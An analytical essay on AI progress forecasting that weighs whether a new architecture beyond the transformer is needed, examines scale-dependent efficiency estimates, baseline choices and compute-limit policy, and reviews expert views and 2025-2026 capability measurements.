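The claim that no new architecture is needed is different from the claim that efficiency, from whatever source, will keep improving at its past rate. *AI 2027* relies on something like the second claim but not the first, since the researchers in its scenario change the architecture. Someone could also hold the first without the second, and expect current designs to become very capable through more compute and data alone.

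Evidence against one claim therefore need not count against the other. If very capable AI requires a new architecture, a forecast based on past efficiency gains can still come true, as long as researchers develop that architecture in time. If efficiency gains slow down, current designs might still lead to very capable AI, but later than forecast.

Forecasts based on effective compute also assume that enough of it will produce the abilities in question. A need for a new architecture would undermine this assumption more than the others, because making a design ten times as efficient doesn't help if it can't learn some task at any size.

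### Known parts and ordinary research

Almost every part of the transformer had a precedent, and by early 2017 several groups had built translation or language models without word-by-word recurrence. One might conclude that ordinary research, in which many people recombine known parts, will also supply whatever later systems need without any rare insight.

The amount of compute used in past research supports the same conclusion. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large models with published designs. All the experiments in the transformer paper took a total of about 4 × 10^19 operations, on one machine with eight GPUs. About half of the 36 innovations needed no more compute than the training of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half needed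 no more hardware than eight H100 chips, which a university group could afford. Nine took almost no training compute, typically because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and need no full training run to confirm the result.

However, this list contains only ideas that worked and that large developers adopted. For every useful combination of known parts there may be hundreds of useless ones, and the transformer's parts seem like an obvious set only in hindsight. In the Google-led and later replications of transformer modifications, most published changes brought no clear benefit, which gives some idea of the failure rate. Barnett also acknowledges that the estimates leave out unsuccessful experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, and most of the later work that confirmed it at large scale.

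ByteNet, ConvS2S and the attention model of Parikh and colleagues were published before the transformer, so another team would probably have reached a similar design within a few years. These precedents are weaker evidence about how long such discoveries take. The accounting of Gundlach and colleagues contains only one architectural change of this size, and a single case is far too little to estimate the wait for the next one.

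Ordinary research is also using more compute. Barnett found that the number of operations used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that needed almost no compute. If this continues, the median in 2028 will be about 10^24 operations, 25,000 times the transformer's figure, and the median hardware will be about 1,000 H100s. Running at full speed, those chips would take around 12 days to perform that many operations. Large companies could easily run such experiments, since these figures are 10 to 100 times lower than those for training leading models in 2025, but most universities could not. The trend may partly reflect how much compute researchers had, because people with more tend to run larger experiments.

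The first argument therefore gives reason to expect that research will keep producing improvements, but it doesn't establish whether they will be large enough or arrive soon enough for a particular forecast to come true.

### One change with most of the measured gain

One could draw the opposite conclusion from Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that, at 2023 levels of compute, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the gains on a log scale. If one architectural change contributed that much, progress comes in jumps, and the next jump may be a long way off. Gundlach and colleagues themselves suggest that future progress may depend more on fundamentally new architectures than on refining existing ones.

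The share is less certain than it sounds, because it rests on an extrapolated comparison with a single-layer LSTM and depends on the compute budget chosen. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the paper's first version, puts the improvements independent of scale at less than 10% of the total when extrapolated to 2025. The current version stops at 2023 and puts their share at 12%. A gain that grows with compute will make up a larger share of the total as compute increases, even if researchers find many other improvements.

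The accounting also covers only part of what makes AI more capable. It measures loss in pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out better data and everything that happens after pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. That gain came from changing how developers train and run the models, and required no new way of passing information between positions. Newer training text also produced a large gain from outside the architecture, contributing a factor of 12 in Patel and Han's small-scale experiments.

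Even if the 72% were exactly right, it would describe when ideas arrived rather than when their benefits appeared. The transformer's estimated advantage over an LSTM is several times larger at 2023 levels of compute than at 2017 levels, and this increase required no new inventions. A single advance can therefore produce years of fairly smooth progress, as long as developers keep buying more compute.

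This gives more reason to be cautious about steady efficiency trends than to expect progress to stall without a new architecture. A developer who finds no further improvements can still lower a transformer's loss by using more training compute. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold each year. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to modern transformers, this growth alone lowers the reducible loss by about 12% a year.

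### The same models against two baselines

A trend in efficiency also depends on the method that researchers use as the baseline. Take a company that trains a new transformer with mixture-of-experts layers every year, with 4.1 times the compute of the year before and no other change. This is the case for which Gundlach and colleagues found 63% yearly growth against an LSTM and none against a dense transformer, one without experts. With an invented starting gain of 1,000 over the LSTM, the figures are:

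| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 3 | 68.9 | 4,330 | 2 |

Both columns describe the same models, and either works in a forecast if used consistently. With the LSTM as the baseline, effective compute grows 6.7-fold a year (4.1 × 1.63). The LSTM's curve has an exponent of 0.067, so the reducible loss falls by about 12% a year. With the dense transformer as the baseline, effective compute grows only 4.1-fold a year, but the exponent is 0.093, so the loss also falls by about 12%.

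Combining the two is a mistake. A forecaster who applies the 6.7-fold growth from the LSTM comparison to the transformer's curve will predict a fall of 16% a year, and after five years will overestimate the company's effective compute by a factor of 1.63^5, or about 11.5. The error is worse if compute stops growing. The company's gain over the LSTM would then stay at its current level, and a forecaster who kept adding 63% a year would predict progress that nothing would cause.

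It is hard to tell how much of this error real forecasts contain. *GATE* cites studies that estimate the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. These studies cover years when training budgets also grew rapidly. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (J. Tillman, Forethought, August 2026) roughly estimates, from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute included, doubling about every 7 months. By the same estimate, efficiency at a fixed 10^18 operations rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM, which can happen only once, so the other improvements raised efficiency much more slowly than that.

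The zero in the example is also uncertain, because it assumes that mixture-of-experts layers give the same twofold gain at every scale. Tillman cites two studies that found larger gains, one of about 7-fold at 10^22 operations and the other of about 20-fold at 10^20, and in both the gain grew with compute. The studies disagree too much to give a reliable rate of growth, but if the gain does grow with compute, the company's efficiency relative to a dense transformer would grow too.

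Efficiency figures can also hide progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers must work hard to keep chips busy as the chips get faster and training runs use more of them. If a company uses the same percentage of its chips' peak speed as a year earlier, its measured algorithmic progress from this work is zero, even though its larger training runs would have been impractical without it. A forecaster could then attribute the whole improvement to compute and underestimate how much research the extra compute required.

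### Substitutes that came close

In 2018, RNMT+, which has no self-attention, matched the big transformer at translation. More recently, xLSTM models reached lower loss than comparable transformers across a wide range of compute budgets, and hybrid models do well with full attention in only a quarter of their layers. If such different designs perform similarly, the choice of design may matter little, and forecasters could reasonably concentrate on compute.

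Some of these differences amount to only a short delay. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a design that needs twice as much compute reaches a given result about six months later. RNMT+ needed 1.7 to 2 times as much GPU time as the transformer, so a world with only RNMT+ might have been about half a year behind at that scale. The 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer at 2023 levels corresponds to a little over four years. This assumes that developers could have kept increasing their budgets, but few companies would have paid 352 times as much for the same model, so the delay could have been much longer.

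Training compute has also grown more than algorithmic efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues start from estimates that, over about a decade, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by more than four orders of magnitude, while the compute used in training grew by seven. But the two are linked. If the largest efficiency gains depend on scale, part of the growth in efficiency would not have happened without the growth in compute, and extra compute would have improved models much less without the transformer.

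The substitutes also shared many of the transformer's other parts, and hybrids keep some self-attention. These results suggest that developers can replace most of the self-attention in a good design, but they provide little evidence about designs that lack the other parts. The single-layer LSTM of Gundlach and colleagues, which lacked most of those parts, fell further behind the transformer as compute grew. LSTMs also improved more slowly than transformers in Droppo and Elibol's experiments on speech.

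Near ties are also limited as evidence because the designs compared all learn from a fixed collection of text or translations, and the studies score them on similar tests. If very capable AI needs an ability that none of these designs has, such as learning a job over months of practice, they could tie on every benchmark and all fall short. So the third argument is a good reason not to worry about which known kind of layer performs best, but it is weak evidence that no unknown design could do much better.

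### Ideas that look minor in small tests

If an idea helps more as compute grows, researchers who test it on small models may underrate it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. Limits on compute would then slow the discovery of new methods as well as the use of known ones.

Suppose, as an invented case, that a new architecture breaks even with the current one at 10^20 operations, and that its advantage grows as fast as the fitted advantage of the 2017-style transformer over the LSTM. Measured by the budget of the current architecture, the gains would be:

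| Budget of the current architecture | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.3 |
| 10^20 | 1 |
| 10^23 | 5.5 |
| 10^26 | 30 |

For a team with 10^18 operations, the new design would need about three times as much compute as the old one, so the team would probably drop it. If the design were dropped for that reason, a company training with 10^26 operations would miss a 30-fold reduction in compute.

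Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives multi-query attention as an example of an advance whose benefits became clear only at scale. Researchers first tested it in 2019 on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and it became important once models were large. Layer normalization, by contrast, sped up training in both small and large networks. But multi-query attention already cut the decoder's time per token by a factor of 12 in Shazeer's original tests, which weakens the example. The example also concerns running a model rather than the compute needed to train it.

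The transformer itself was not hard to recognize. On the fitted curves, the 2017-style transformer and the LSTM break even at about 3 × 10^12 operations, which one of the GPUs used in 2017 could perform in under a second. This estimate extrapolates the curves well below the measured range, but it suggests that the transformer would have won any realistic test on text. In Droppo and Elibol's speech experiments, however, LSTMs were better at small sizes, so a team with little compute could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

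Researchers can also look for a steeper scaling curve instead of a better score at one size. The final experiments of Gundlach and colleagues found a clear difference in scaling exponents in three days on eight V100 GPUs, an older type of chip. A similar test would identify the invented architecture above even while it still scored worse, if its curve followed a power law at small sizes too. Tuning is the difficult part, because a new design needs good settings at every size.

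Tillman thinks more compute also makes discovery easier by making the gain from an idea like the transformer so large that even a careless test reveals it. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, a badly built one might be only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but the gain would still be obvious. Tillman pictures pools of possible improvements that become available once experiments reach a certain size.

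This picture has consequences for policy. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10^24 operations, and assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold every year. After five years at that rate, a run at the limit would achieve what takes 243 times as much compute today. If efficiency instead doubled every 13 months, Tillman's figure for fixed compute, the multiple would be only about 25. The limit would then stay effective for longer, and there would be less need to restrict research as well as compute. This calculation is rough, because the 13-month figure refers to 10^18 operations and includes the one-time gain from the transformer. By contrast, *AI 2040*, a proposal to increase training runs to 10^32 operations by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress, would be harder to carry out, because the larger experiments would keep revealing improvements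 that the policy was meant to delay.

Tillman finds that the argument can go either way on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms with a fixed amount of compute. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than it seemed, which suggests such an explosion is less likely. But if each level of compute makes a new set of improvements possible, past progress is a poor guide to what AI researchers could find with much more compute.

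Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which seems to contradict the fourth argument. But Barnett measured how much compute it took to introduce an innovation, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the innovation was worth at different scales. The transformer took so little compute to invent that it would have fit under either of Barnett's limits, yet most of its estimated value appears only at compute budgets far above them. A strict limit on compute might therefore leave many inventions possible but greatly reduce their benefits. Barnett's count also treats all 36 innovations as equal, so it can't show whether a limit would block the most valuable ones.

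### Who expects new ideas to be necessary

Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He favors systems that learn to predict how the world changes, using an internal representation rather than words. He objects mainly to what language models learn from and what they learn to predict. Research models of the kind he favors have used transformer layers, so he could be right about language models even if the 2017 architecture, or something close to it, remains in use.

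Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, now with much larger computers. He argued that current models generalize far worse than people do. He, too, was calling for new ideas about learning, which might or might not involve a new architecture.

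The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes closest to asking for a different architecture, since he has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, September 2026) reports that he disputed that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest released model, is AGI. One can agree with him about Astra and still expect later models of the same general kind to be AGI.

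People who expect rapid progress usually argue from trends and say little about design. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that AI systems are "likely to get better a lot faster than people expect", and points to their rising benchmark scores. The AI Futures Project is more specific, but its scenario doesn't depend on the current architecture being good enough. By the time OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, needs a new design, its AI systems are doing much of the research. If AI can take over research before progress reaches the limits of the current architecture, a forecaster doesn't have to know which architecture will replace it.

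The disagreement is therefore less about the transformer than it seems. LeCun and Sutskever could accept that self-attention works well and still expect current training methods to fall short. In the *AI 2027* scenario, progress also requires new ideas. The scenario differs from their views mainly on how soon those ideas will come and who will find them.

### What the gains of 2025 and 2026 can show

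The recent gains are large. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, the research organization METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In May 2026, METR reported that this time horizon was at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. Epoch AI's figures for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 40 benchmarks, rose from 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 14 points a year.

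These figures are evidence against the prediction that current methods would stop improving in 2025 or 2026, and evidence that progress can continue without a publicly known departure from the transformer. The index began to rise faster in 2024, around when developers introduced reasoning models. Tillman thinks one part of this change, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, was probably the largest single advance of the last few years. This training rewards a model for correct answers and works with any architecture that can write out its reasoning.

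This kind of training may depend on scale. Training can only reward a model for problems it solves, so a very weak model learns almost nothing from it. Tillman thinks the training probably depends strongly on scale but finds no conclusive evidence, partly because nobody has a clear way to measure how well the resulting skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks. If Tillman is right, the recent gains needed large models as well as a new training method, and would have been smaller without the growth in compute.

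The same figures are much weaker evidence about whether the 2017 architecture is sufficient. OpenAI and Anthropic keep most details of their leading models' designs secret. Even if all of these models were plain transformers, a rising score would show only that the design hadn't reached its limit on those tests, not where that limit is. A model can do well on tasks that take a person 16 hours and still be unable to learn from months of work, which is closer to what Sutskever and LeCun think is missing.

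A new architecture in a leading model would not prove that the old one had failed. Moonshot AI adopted hybrid layers largely because they make long texts cheaper to process, and companies will switch designs whenever the savings justify the effort. To find out whether a new architecture was necessary, researchers would have to train the old one with the same data, compute and care, then test both on the ability in question.
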